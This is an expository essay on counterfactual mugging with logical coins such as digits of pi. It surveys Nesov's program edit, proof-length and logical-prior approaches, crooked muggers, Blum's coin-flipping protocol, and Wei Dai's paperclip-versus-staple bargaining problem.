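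The problem arises without Omega too. A deterministic program's output follows from its code, so when the program considers an action it won't take, it supposes something mathematically false. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents needs an account of such suppositions. Functional decision theory relies on them, and *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate probabilities under them. It asks why an agent couldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". That supposition is possible because some agents do choose A. But it doesn't help with pi, because whether the 10,001st digit is even doesn't depend on the kind of agent.

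### Nesov's edit

Nesov proposed a method in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. His agent is a short program with a procedure, Pi(n), that calculates the nth digit of pi. Suppose its strategy is:

`if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then pay $100`

Someone might write this program to cheat Omega. It pays only on odd digits, and Omega never asks for money on odd digits, so it can't lose anything. If Omega simply ran it on position 10,001, it would see the program pay and might hand over the $10,000. Nesov's Omega instead replaces the expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)), which is true at that position, with "false":

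`if false then pay $100`

The edited program pays nothing, so Omega keeps its money. The same test gives sensible results for other simple strategies:

| Strategy | Edited program at position 10,001 | Winnings at position 10,001 (digit 5) | Winnings at position 10,000 (digit 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if odd | Refuses | $0 | $0 |
| Pay if even | Pays | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Always pay | Pays | $10,000 | −$100 |
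| Never pay | Refuses | $0 | $0 |

Nesov pointed out that Omega does the same thing with a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega replaces "heads" with "tails" in the program and runs it. This is why he rejected the intuition that only the coin could have turned out differently.

The edit by Nesov's Omega also avoids contradiction, because it replaces the calculation with a different value and leaves an ordinary program with a definite output. If you instead added the false statement "the 10,001st digit is even" to the truths of arithmetic, you could prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses, since in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

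Omega still has to find the right place to edit. A reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies column by column would write 8 for 3 × 3, then 3 for 1 × 3, and get 38. But a computer that multiplies in binary might never multiply 3 by 3, in which case it would still get 39. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?" He thought a supposition like this makes sense only if you can say where in the system the fact is.

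### If 1 were even

A commenter, probably Wei Dai, asked whether Nesov would still pay if the bet were on the 10,000th positive integer, or simply on the number 0, instead of the 10,000th digit of pi. The commenter also asked how, if so, Omega would work out what happens when 0 is odd or 1 is even.

It is unclear where Omega should make that edit. Suppose a program tests whether a number is odd by subtracting 2 until it reaches 0 or 1. If Omega changes the last step so that 1 counts as even, the program will classify every odd number as even. If Omega changes only the program's answer for 1, the program will classify 1 as even and 3 as odd. Either edit could count as showing what the program would do if 1 were even.

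The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer for the number 1 or for the digit of pi. What Omega computes is "more or less arbitrary" and depends on Omega's code. If you knew that code and the reward were large enough, you would rewrite yourself so that Omega's edit gave the result you wanted. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it never wants to replace its own way of making decisions. The commenter argued that no agent can be reflectively consistent if it must handle every bet of this kind.

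Nesov replied that the difference is one of degree. The 10,000th digit of pi has little to do with most of what an agent knows, so one can trace its influence back to a single calculation. The parity of 1 affects far more, which makes the edit difficult and unintuitive, but he trusted that the same idea would extend to it. He agreed that much depends on how Omega understands the question.

His reply works for his own example, where nearly everyone would edit the program in the same place. It works less well for two programs that always behave identically but calculate the digit in different ways. Omega's edit might change the calculation in one but not the other, so Omega could pay only one of them.

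### Telling the agent a false digit

The same commenter described a version that does have an objective answer. Omega can ask what you would do if you were *told* that the digit is even. It gives your program that announcement and sees what the program does. This is possible even if the digit of pi is odd, because the announcement can be false.

This version works just like a coin unless you check the announcement. If you do check, your simulated self will catch the lie, which it couldn't do with a coin.

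Omega's test still has a definite result, but it now measures how you respond to a false announcement. You could take advantage of this by paying only when Omega's announcement is false. At position 10,001, the simulated you pays, so the real you gets $10,000. At position 10,000, the announcement is true and you refuse. If odd and even are equally likely, this policy is worth

0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000

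which is $50 more than always paying. To prevent this, Omega would have to ask what you would do if the digit were even *and you had checked it*. It would then need to edit your calculation, and the earlier difficulties return.

In another version, Omega makes its prediction before it knows the digit, so it needs neither an edit nor a false announcement. Suppose that today nobody, including Omega, can carry out more than 10^5 steps of computation, which isn't enough to learn anything about the 10^10th digit of pi. Later, everyone will have 10^100 steps, which is more than enough. Today Omega estimates the probability *p* that you will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be even. Later, if the digit is even, you can choose whether to pay the $1. If it is odd, Omega pays you $10 with probability *p*.

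The bet is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 to you today if Omega is sure that you will pay, and nothing if it is sure that you will refuse. So you do better as someone who pays, even though you will know the digit by the time you pay. This supports Nesov's view that one should pay, without relying on his edit. But this argument holds only if Omega commits before anyone can calculate the digit.

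### Choosing the shorter proof

Another method that doesn't require finding a place to edit is to assume the false statement and see which conclusion has the shortest proof. Suppose that the trillionth digit of pi is odd and that an agent's program pays if the digit is even. If you assume that the digit is even, you can prove in a few lines that the agent pays. You could also prove that it refuses, but you would have to calculate the digit, find that it is odd and use the contradiction. That proof is much longer, so on this rule Omega should conclude that the agent would pay.

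The rule can't give two answers as long as the false statement has no short refutation. If there were short proofs both that the agent pays and that it refuses, you could combine them into a short proof that the digit isn't even. The supposition also applies to every calculator in the story, inside or outside the agent, so Omega doesn't have to find each one.

The rule fails when the false statement is easy to refute. Showing that 1 is not even takes only a line or two, so proofs that the agent pays and proofs that it refuses are about equally short. The same could happen with a digit of pi if there were a quick way to calculate it and the agent's program were complicated. A commenter asked why an agent should lose its reward for that reason. Someone replied that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent.

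The length of a proof also depends on the axioms. If someone adds "the trillionth digit is odd" as an axiom, refuting "the trillionth digit is even" takes one line. Two agents that have memorized different theorems could therefore disagree about what would happen if the digit were even.

### The 2013 workshop

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to turn proof length into a complete decision procedure. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. The workshop started by contrasting a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, with a "smart" agent, which finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 and should apparently refuse. But if the stupid agent writes the smart one, as in Slepnev's successor-program argument, it will want the smart one to pay.

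The participants therefore wanted the smart agent to inherit a "logical prior" from its creator. The agent should use those old probabilities when Omega asks for $100, but still calculate the digit if someone offers it a plain bet on whether the digit is odd.

The participants first tried adapting a construction by Benja Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, which builds a random mathematical theory one axiom at a time. If the theory so far proves or refutes a statement, nothing changes. Otherwise, the construction adds either the statement or its denial at random. To allow for theories in which pi has the wrong digits, the participants checked only for *short* proofs of a contradiction. But then the process could reach a point where adding either the statement or its denial would produce a short contradiction, leaving no way to continue. They considered going back to adjust the probabilities,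 but worried that these might never converge.

Next they gave each theory a quality score, equal to its chance of passing a randomly chosen test of consistency. They could then say that A would lead to B if "A and B" scored as highly as A alone. But by this rule, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, would lead both to its own consistency and to its own inconsistency. Those axioms don't settle whether they are consistent, so one can add either answer to them without creating a contradiction.

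The third attempt seemed to work. It uses a process that generates proofs at random, with longer ones less likely, and throws out the invalid ones. To find out what would happen if the agent ran some program, the method uses only proofs that begin by supposing the agent runs it and end with a statement of the agent's payoff. The probability of each payoff is the chance that such a proof ends with it. For example, if each extra line halves the chance of generating a proof, a 20-line proof that ends with $10,000 is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as a 30-line proof that ends with $0. If those are the only two relevant proofs, the probability of $10,000 is about 99.9%.

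This also works in a false theory, such as Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even". The agent can give some weight to that theory and some to the theory in which the digit is odd, then choose the action that does best on average. But an agent that weights the two equally would accept a plain bet on the digit at even odds instead of calculating it. Wei Dai solved this by having the agent choose a program to run next rather than an action. The agent can then choose a program that calculates the digit before betting on it, but pays Omega whether the digit is even or odd.

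The procedure solves the problem only with "a suitable prior", and the workshop didn't say which false theories the agent should consider or how much weight to give each. It also has the same weakness as proof length, because in a theory where 1 is even, every possible payoff has a short proof, so the probabilities would depend on little more than how long each payoff takes to write down.

### An agent unsure of its own code

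In a comment on Nesov's post, Wei Dai introduced the argument that an agent should pay because it can't tell a real even digit from an edited calculation. Dai's theory had assumed that an agent knows its own source code, and he suggested that the bet might be about uncertainty over that code.

This reasoning doesn't require the agent to believe that pi could have been different. The agent can accept that the digit has only one possible value and still not know what it is. Nesov later described the situation differently. He thought an agent can know its code perfectly and still be uncertain about what the code will do, because it may not have run it.

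Wei Dai's argument works only if the edited copy can't notice the edit. An agent could look for the edit by connecting the digit to as many other mathematical facts as it can and checking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it must be the edited copy, so it pays; otherwise it refuses. Whenever this works, the agent gets the $10,000 on odd digits without losing $100 on even ones. Omega could respond by editing the other facts too, but it would have to decide how much of mathematics to change.

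### A reasoner that already knows pi

Omega could also use conditional probability instead of editing anything. It would start from beliefs that hadn't yet settled the digit and work out how likely you are to pay, given that the digit is even. *Logical counterfactuals are brittle use conditionals* argues for formulating updateless decision theory this way, and reports that Wei Dai preferred something similar. Its main reason is that edits are too sensitive to small differences between programs. If two agents in a prisoner's dilemma try to follow the same theory but take slightly different shortcuts, they are running different programs. An edit to one then has no effect on the other, so neither has a reason to cooperate. With conditional probability, they only need to be similar enough for one agent's choice to be evidence about the other's.

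For a digit of pi, this method needs beliefs that leave both parities possible. If "even" has probability zero, calculating what happens given that the digit is even means dividing by zero.

A *universal inductor* doesn't provide such beliefs, though one might expect it to, since it is a version of a logical inductor that starts without any proofs and so might stay uncertain about mathematics until it is given some. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why. A short program can print the digits of pi forever, while a sequence that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program to describe. A universal inductor favors sequences with short descriptions, so once it has seen enough of pi, it predicts the rest correctly, even if it hasn't been given the axioms. It can be uncertain about which mathematical theory applies without being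 uncertain about the result of a calculation.

Suppose Omega offers this reasoner a bet that wins $2 if a distant binary digit of pi is 1 and costs $1 if it is 0, on the usual condition that the reasoner would pay when asked. Given enough of the earlier digits and unlimited time to think, the reasoner is almost certain of the distant digit. It adopts a policy of paying if the digit is 1, since it then doesn't expect Omega to ask, and a policy of refusing if the digit is 0. It therefore wins the $2 when it can and never loses the $1, provided that Omega's test doesn't change what it knows about the digit.

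That knowledge would be very hard for Omega to remove, because the reasoner's beliefs come from a market of traders using every efficient strategy. Some calculate pi by well-known methods, some by methods that nobody has invented yet, and some in encrypted form. Others estimate the digits by random sampling, or check their own work and report an error if anything has changed. To fool all of them, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics. If it changes only the obvious calculations, whether the reasoner gets its $2 depends on which traders happen to dominate the market.

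A commenter objected that this misses the point of the original bet, which uses a digit that the agent can't work out in advance. The objection is fair, because the result depends on unlimited computation, and a real reasoner would still be uncertain about a sufficiently remote digit. But the result does show that withholding proofs from a powerful reasoner isn't enough to keep it ignorant of pi.

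### Editing a mind that nobody wrote by hand

Nesov's program has one line that mentions the digit, but most minds have no such line. This came up in 2025 in the comments on *VDT*, a joke post that proposed solving decision theory by asking a chatbot which choice had the best "vibes". One commenter saw no real puzzle about logical coins. They thought you should obviously pay if Omega edits your knowledge of the digit, and everything that follows from it, in a causal graph of your mind (a diagram of which things influence which others).

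Another commenter asked for a procedure that would turn any mind into such a graph, and suggested trying it on something simple, like GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The commenter suspected that no simple or unique procedure exists. If so, the right choice depends on exactly what Omega does. You might be able to trick Omega, or you might have to decide whether the reward is worth rewriting yourself into something it can interpret.

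The first commenter admitted they hadn't formalized the edit. They suggested giving an agent its mathematical beliefs as a separate input, so that Omega would know what to change. That would work for an agent designed that way, but we would still need a way to find such beliefs in a mind that doesn't store them separately. The commenter also accepted that the size of the edit matters. Omega might change one digit, or it might change your memories so that you had always thought pi began 3.15. A third commenter, who thought logical muggings could work, doubted that anyone could remove the subjective element completely.

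### How likely was the impossible case?

Even if everyone agrees on the edit, the agent still needs to know how likely the other result was. Suppose Omega bets on the first digit of 2^65536, which is 2. It asks for $10 if the digit is even, and pays $9 if it is odd and you would have paid the $10. If you treat odd and even as equally likely, paying loses 50 cents on average:

0.5 × $9 − 0.5 × $10 = −$0.50

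But the first digits of very large powers tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common than large ones. It gives an even first digit a probability of only 39.11%, so a policy of paying is worth

0.6089 × $9 − 0.3911 × $10 = $1.57

You know that the digit is 2, so you need the probability you would have assigned if you hadn't known it. For a remote digit of pi, almost everyone would choose one half. For other mathematical facts, your answer may depend on how much other mathematics you imagine forgetting.

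A coin raises few of these difficulties, because you can't rule out the other result by reasoning alone. Any Omega that tells your program "tails" and runs it will therefore get the same answer. For a digit of pi, the question of what you would have done if the digit had been odd has an answer only once someone specifies the procedure for answering it.

This makes it harder to refuse to pay simply because a world with a different pi is impossible. If the digit is 5 and Omega pays according to what an edited program does, the money it pays is real. The same point makes it harder to insist that a digit must work just like a coin. If Omega's edit is undetectable and the agent had to choose its policy before knowing the digit, the agent should always pay, even if it can calculate the digit. If Omega merely makes a false announcement, an agent that can calculate the digit does better by paying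 only when it catches the lie. If Omega doesn't reveal its procedure, the agent has to guess which of these bets it is facing.

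## Who chooses the coin or the digit

An agent that faces a bet on pi should also ask why the bet is about this particular digit. A mugger who looks up the digits first can always pick an even one, so he collects $100 from everybody who pays and never owes anyone $10,000.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objected that Omega could have known the 10,000th digit beforehand, which would give it a reliable way to take your money. Nesov replied that Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on how the digit turns out. He wrote that "Omega is not trying to win" and that it only carries out the thought experiment.

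That answers the objection to the thought experiment, since Nesov can stipulate what Omega is like. It also shows that the bet is worth taking only if the mugger might have asked about an odd digit, because the expected gain of $4,950 is an average over an odd digit and an even one. A mugger who would only ever ask about even digits can sincerely promise to pay on an odd one, because he will never have to.

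An updateless agent that knows the mugger uses only losing digits will refuse to pay, because a policy of paying is worth −$100 even before it sees the digit. The agent loses money only if it is wrong about how the mugger chose the digit.

Soto's version of the bet has a prize of $1,000. He would ask you for a random number before you know what the game is, so that you can be confident he didn't pick a digit he knew to be even.

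### How many crooked muggers an agent can afford

Suppose the agent can't tell honest muggers from crooked ones. A share *q* of them pick a digit that they know will lose, and the rest pick without looking. A policy of paying is then worth

4,950(1 − *q*) − 100*q*

per mugger, which is positive as long as *q* is below about 0.98. With Soto's prize, an honest game is worth only $450, and the limit falls to about 0.82.

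The limits look even more generous to an agent that has just heard the request, because honest muggers ask for money only half the time, while crooked ones always do. When *q* is at its limit of 0.98, 99 out of every 100 requests come from crooks. For each honest request there is, on average, one honest game that the agent wins, and the $10,000 from that game exactly covers 100 payments of $100. With Soto's prize, the agent breaks even when 90 requests in 100 are crooked. An updateless agent could therefore have reason to pay even when it is nearly certain that the mugger is a cheat.

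But *q* will probably change once people know that the agent pays. An honest mugger loses $4,950 on average to each agent that pays, so hardly anyone has a reason to be one, whereas a crooked mugger gains $100 each time. An agent known for paying will therefore attract crooks, unlike one known for refusing. Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly point out that people have a significant incentive to put a causal agent in any situation where it will voluntarily lose money to them. Fifty visits from crooks, who can come back every day, are enough to cancel the average gain from one honest game.

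### Tossing coins at home

A mugger can do the same thing with real coins. He tosses a fair coin at home and looks for a victim only if it lands tails. Everything he then says about the coin is true, but he never owes the prize, and the calculation with *q* gives the same result as before. The harm comes from choosing which bets to offer after seeing their outcomes, which doesn't require a mathematical fact.

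Still, this kind of selection is easier with digits. You can protect yourself from the coin tosser by asking for a fresh toss that you both watch, because nobody can select a result that doesn't exist yet. Asking for a fresh digit of pi doesn't help if the mugger has a table of them, because every digit was fixed before you agreed to the bet.

Against a mugger who wants to win, a digit must be hard for the mugger to work out when he picks it, as well as hard for the agent. *How to Gamble Against All Odds* (2013), a paper on betting and computation, describes the same limit in games, where a player can use a patterned sequence in place of true randomness if the pattern is too complicated for the other players to recognize.

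### What an agent would pay to change the source

The choice of source also matters to an agent that pays after a losing coin toss but refuses after a losing digit. An honest Omega that cared about its money would prefer to play this agent with a digit, because a coin costs it $4,950 on average. With a digit, Omega loses nothing, because it predicts the refusal and keeps the prize.

Suppose a clerk decides which source Omega will use. The clerk has picked a digit of pi that neither the clerk nor the agent knows, and offers to replace it with a coin toss for a fee. The agent expects nothing from the digit and $4,950 from the coin, so it will accept any fee below $4,950. If the clerk charges $4,900, the agent ends up $5,100 ahead after heads and $5,000 behind after tails, for an average gain of $50. An agent that pays on both sources expects $4,950 from either, so it has no reason to pay the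 fee.

The clerk makes a lot of money, but the customer also gains, because what it buys is worth more to it than the fee. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's trap, by contrast, the causal buyer is certain to end up poorer than if he had turned down every offer. The clerk's customer in effect buys a way to bind itself, as it could with a contract that penalized refusal. It pays so much only because it has no other way to commit. If somebody else sold such contracts for $1, the clerk couldn't charge much more than $1 either.

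The clerk's offer looks more like exploitation if Omega was going to use a coin all along, because the clerk is then threatening to replace the coin with a digit unless the agent pays $4,900 to keep what it already had. A clerk with enough power could extort money from any agent by threatening to cancel the game, but people would notice a canceled game. A switch between two sources with the same odds looks harmless to everyone except this agent, so treating the sources differently gives other people an easy way to put pressure on it. How much the agent loses as a result depends on how often someone else gets to choose the source.

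In return, the agent loses nothing to muggers who look up digits. If more than 98% of those who bet on digits are crooked, refusing them is the better policy for anybody. But the rule is a crude protection against crooks, because it turns down an honest mugger who drew the digit's position from a hat and pays a crooked one who tosses coins at home. An agent would do better to ask who picked the source and what they knew when they picked it.

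### Betting against a better calculator

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev treats a policy of paying as an ordinary bet on the digit. The terms look suspiciously good, because somebody is offering 100 to 1 on what seems to be an even chance, and they may have already calculated the digit. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*, where the people most eager to bet at your odds tend to be the ones who know those odds are wrong.

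The traditional standard for rational betting offers no protection here. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that someone is willing to accept but that is certain to lose them money overall. A well-known argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose odds violate them. But Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that a bookmaker can also do this if he knows just one logical fact that you don't, so you would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such bookmaker. For example, if you treat a digit as equally likely to be odd or even, a bookmaker who knows it is even can sell you a bet on "odd" that is bound to lose.

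Logical induction sets a standard that a limited reasoner can meet, but it rules out only unlimited profits at limited risk. A mugger who uses one digit that makes the reasoner lose gains only $100, so he does not exploit the reasoner in this sense. A trader could have the first million digits of pi built into its program and win a bet on every one of them. The reasoner would still count as a logical inductor, since the trader's winnings stop when the list runs out. A mugger who calculates new digits on a much faster computer might keep winning forever, but the definition covers only traders with efficient strategies, so the guarantee doesn't apply if his calculations take too long to count as efficient.

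It is also hard to say when the protection begins. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which the reasoner's price will stay close to $1. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

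*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves a result that applies more directly to muggers, because it concerns choices instead of prices. The paper's agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers many hypotheses about how to make them. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall far enough short of the promises.

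Suppose this agent repeatedly chooses between 40 cents for certain and a ticket that pays $1 if some remote binary digit of pi is 1. If nobody has selected the digits and the agent can't predict them, the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and predicts 49 cents will slightly underestimate the average payoff, so the agent learns to take the ticket. Now suppose a rival with a faster computer chooses the positions and always picks one where the digit is 0. Each time the agent tests the hypothesis, it gets nothing, 49 cents less than predicted. The agent learns to take the 40 cents without working out any digits or discovering what the rival is doing.

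In general, if one option guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that much. An opponent who calculates better than the agent therefore can't keep taking money from it at a steady rate forever, though he may take a lot before the agent has learned. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that their agent need not give even odds on digits of pi at first. They also think that no theory can determine what odds to give on a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's.

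This protection would be a disadvantage in Omega's game. Under the theory, an agent learns which option brings the highest reward in the present decision, and handing over $100 never does. An agent that met only such requests would learn to refuse them all, including those from honest muggers.

### Letting the victim or the public pick

The agent doesn't have to learn from its losses if the mugger doesn't choose the digit. Soto's safeguard is to let the victim choose, and he asks for the number before he explains the game. A victim who heard the rules first could look up pi and name position 10,001, where the digit is 5, and the mugger would then face the rigged bet.

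However, asking early gives a dishonest mugger another way to cheat. He can ask 1,000 people for a number, look up the digits and explain the game only to the 500 or so whose digits are even. They all lose, even though they chose their own positions. To rule this out, the mugger has to commit to playing before he hears the number. For example, he could leave a signed description of the game with a third person and let you read it after you have named your position.

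Both sides could instead take the position from a public source, such as next week's lottery numbers. They must name the exact draw in advance, or the mugger could wait and then pick whichever lottery suits him. Cryptographers often assume in their designs that everybody can read the same random sequence, called a common random string. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, one of the main motivations for this assumption is that people who don't trust each other can produce such a sequence themselves.

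### Coin flipping by telephone

In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), the computer scientist Manuel Blum described how two people can toss a coin from a distance. In his example, Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice say that she has flipped the coin and he has lost.

Blum's simplest solution uses a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. Alice secretly picks a whole number, applies the function and sends Bob the result. Bob guesses whether her number is odd or even. She then reveals the number, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that the result matches the one she sent. The function never gives the same result for two different numbers, so she can't change her number after hearing his guess.

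While Bob is guessing, Alice's number is much like a remote digit of pi to him. The result she sent already determines it, so with enough computing power he could work it out and cheat. Blum also worried that a suitable function might not exist, since it must hide even whether the number is odd.

His main method removes Bob's advantage. Bob multiplies two secret primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and tells Alice the product *n*. Alice picks a random number, squares it, divides by *n* and sends Bob the remainder. Several numbers give the same remainder, and a quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol labels half of them +1 and half −1. Bob has to guess the label of Alice's number.

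If *n* = 21 (3 × 7) and Alice picks 2, she sends 4. But 5, 16 and 19 also leave a remainder of 4 when squared and divided by 21. The labels are −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob can find all four numbers, but he still cannot tell which one Alice picked, however fast his computer is.

Alice could cheat if she found a number with the other label, because she could then reveal whichever one made Bob's guess wrong. But having both numbers would also give her the factors of *n*. For instance, the difference between 2 and 5 is 3, which divides 21. With large primes, she can't find a second number unless she can factor *n*. Blum used primes of 80 digits and assumed that 1,000 Cray-1 supercomputers couldn't factor their product in five years. Mathematicians have since factored products of that length, so a modern version needs larger primes.

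In this method, extra computing power can help only Alice. An agent tossing a coin with a much more powerful one should therefore play Alice and let the other play Bob. It should also test *n*, because a badly chosen *n* would let Bob work out the label. Blum has Alice challenge Bob 80 times to produce a number with a label of her choosing, and a bad *n* would pass with a probability of only 1 in 2^80. The method assumes that Bob can't predict which number Alice will pick, and Blum gives both of them true random number generators.

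A group can toss a coin in a similar way. Keybase (2019), a chat company, built a version in which each participant's device picks a random secret and sends the others a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint fixes the secret without revealing it. Once everyone has sent a fingerprint, they all reveal their secrets and combine them. In the simplest case, each secret is 0 or 1, and the coin is tails if the total is odd. If at least one participant chose fairly, odd and even are equally likely whatever the others did, so a participant who chooses fairly doesn't have to trust the others.

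The same method could pick a position in pi, with each side sealing a number and the sum giving the position. The mugger can't steer the sum towards an even digit because he has to seal his number before he sees yours. But the two sides could also just check whether the sum is odd or even, without using pi. The randomness comes from the sealed numbers, as in Nesov's random-position game, so even someone who pays only on coins could accept this bet.

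Someone who dislikes the result can still walk away. Alice learns who won before Bob does and could hang up, while Bob could claim that her last message never arrived. Keybase warns that a dishonest participant can't change the outcome of a flip but can stop it from finishing. If a mugger leaves whenever he would owe $10,000 and stays whenever you would owe $100, he is choosing his bets by their outcomes, like the man who tosses coins at home.

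Blum deals with parties who walk away when they lose by having both sides sign the important messages, so that a judge can force them to finish. Without a judge, two parties can reduce the advantage of walking away by exchanging more messages, but they can't eliminate it. A deposit would also work in Omega's game. If the mugger has to leave $10,000 with a third person, who gives it to you if he disappears, he gains nothing by leaving when he loses.

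## Bargaining over a digit that is already settled

Deposits and signed messages hold people to deals they have made. Wei Dai asked whether an agent can also owe something under a deal it never made, but would have accepted if somebody had proposed it before the agent knew a particular digit of pi.

In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai (2012) asks you to imagine that you are a paperclip maximizer, an agent that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Omega tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples and put you in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples and put a staple maximizer in control. You check the digit yourself and confirm that it is odd.

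The staple maximizer now asks you to give it control of the universe. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted to agree that whichever of you got control would give it to the other.

| Digit | Who gets control | If that agent keeps it | If that agent hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Clippy | 10^10 paperclips | 10^20 staples |
| Even | Staply | 10^10 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

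Before the agents know the digit, each has an even chance of getting control. If both would keep control, each expects 0.5 × 10^10 of the thing it wants. If both would hand control over, each expects 0.5 × 10^20, ten billion times as much.

Dai found it awkward either to accept or to reject Staply's argument. If Staply is right, you should honor deals you would have made before learning what you now know, and it is unclear how far that obligation extends. If Staply is wrong, it may follow that you should have refused the swap even before you knew the digit.

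### How knowing the digit removes the loser's leverage

One commenter pointed out that two players face a prisoner's dilemma when neither knows which of them has won. The table gives the paperclips Clippy expects, then the staples Staply expects.

| | Staply would hand over | Staply would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy would hand over | 5 × 10^19, 5 × 10^19 | 0, 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9 |
| Clippy would keep | 5 × 10^19 + 5 × 10^9, 0 | 5 × 10^9, 5 × 10^9 |

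Clippy gains 5 × 10^9 paperclips by being an agent that keeps control, whatever Staply would do. So not knowing the digit isn't enough to produce the swap. Two causal agents would need an enforceable contract, but two functional agents could swap without one if each knew that the other reasoned the same way.

Once they know the digit is odd, they no longer face a dilemma. Clippy chooses between 10^10 paperclips and none, and Staply has no choice to make. The large prize can only go from the winner to the loser. Staply can't threaten to withhold its half of the swap, because it could have delivered that half only if the digit were even.

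Both agents are worse off because they know the digit. Clippy could have expected 5 × 10^19 paperclips under the swap but now gets 10^10, while Staply gets nothing. If the digit were even, their roles would be reversed. The commenter thought this didn't sound right and that there should be some way to make the larger prize available.

Economists call a similar loss the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose hail will ruin one of two farms, and nobody knows which. The farmers would agree to insure each other, but if they first learn from a perfect forecast which farm it will be, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) explains that revealing the true state of the world before people trade leaves no risk-sharing deal that benefits both sides. News that settles only part of the uncertainty can help when the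 available assets don't cover every risk, because people can then hedge the remaining risks better.

This explains why the swap is no longer on offer, but it doesn't support Staply's claim. The ruined farmer can't collect on a policy that nobody signed. The market for such policies is also more fragile when they depend on a digit of pi, because either side can destroy it just by calculating the digit.

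### Keeping the universe or giving it away

The simplest reply to Staply is that Clippy wants paperclips, and handing over the universe produces none. One participant in the discussion defended keeping control by arguing that an informed winner can't receive the loser's prize, so nothing is wrong with that prize becoming unavailable. He soon withdrew this argument, under which knowledge makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker.

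Another problem with the argument is that it applies equally to coin tosses, so anyone who would pay Omega after losing one can't accept it as it stands. Somebody who knows that a coin has made them the winner can't receive the loser's prize either. If Clippy would keep the universe when a digit decides the outcome but surrender it when a coin does, Clippy needs the further claim that you learn what exists from a digit but only where you are from a coin toss.

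Dai's argument for giving way is the successor-program argument with larger stakes. Suppose Omega explains the setup before you can calculate the digit, and offers to replace you with an agent that would hand over control. If Staply would do the same, accepting turns an even chance of 10^10 paperclips into an even chance of 10^20. Dai noted that his first version of updateless decision theory would accept the replacement, and that his second would hand over control without being replaced. If handing over control is a mistake, both theories are wrong, and Dai asked what the correct theory would be.

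His opponent asked what the replacement would achieve if Clippy will have plenty of computing power later, since Clippy could put off the decision until it had calculated the digit. He made exceptions for an agent that might be short of computing power later and for one that might have to show its commitment to others who couldn't follow its more complicated reasoning. The second exception seems to fit this bargain well, since Staply has no reason to give up a universe unless it can tell that Clippy would have done the same.

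Clippy has the same doubt about Staply. In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, one participant argued that you can't tell whether Staply's offer is fair without asking how Staply would have judged you in the impossible world where it had control. Dai agreed that the question arises, but thought answering it was part of solving his problem. In counterfactual mugging with a digit, you have to say how Omega works out the impossible case just to state the problem.

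Clippy has little reason to trust Staply's word, because Staply knows it will never have to give up the other universe. Clippy would instead have to examine Staply's program and work out what Staply would do if the digit were even, which brings back the problem of where to edit.

If Clippy could be sure that Staply reasoned the same way, Staply wouldn't need to ask. One reader concluded that Clippy should then give up any universe that turned out better for staples, even if it learned this from astronomy and Omega never appeared. He found this counterintuitive, but suspected that his intuition came from dealing with humans, because we can't know that another person would do the same in our place. His conclusion also requires that Staply could have been in charge of a universe that favored paperclips, since otherwise Clippy gains nothing from the policy.

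### The impossible pair

Another way to recover the larger prize is to count four players. When the digit is odd, two of them exist, a Clippy who has won and a Staply who has lost. The other two, a Staply who has won and a Clippy who has lost, are impossible because they require the digit to be even.

The four players all know the rules but disagree about the digit and about who has won, so they choose a policy together using only what they all know. They adopt "the winner hands over control" because it gives each kind of agent an expected 5 × 10^19. Each then checks what the policy requires in its own situation, and the real Clippy gives up the universe.

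The impossible pair would know that they are impossible. The commenter who proposed this reading compared them to a theory made up of the standard axioms for whole numbers plus the statement that those axioms lead to a contradiction. The theory implies that it is itself inconsistent, but one can still prove things in it.

The comparison makes the impossible pair's beliefs seem more coherent than they are. That theory is consistent if the standard axioms are, but anyone who calculates the millionth digit can refute the impossible Clippy's belief that it is even. The pair can reason sensibly only if they don't finish that calculation.

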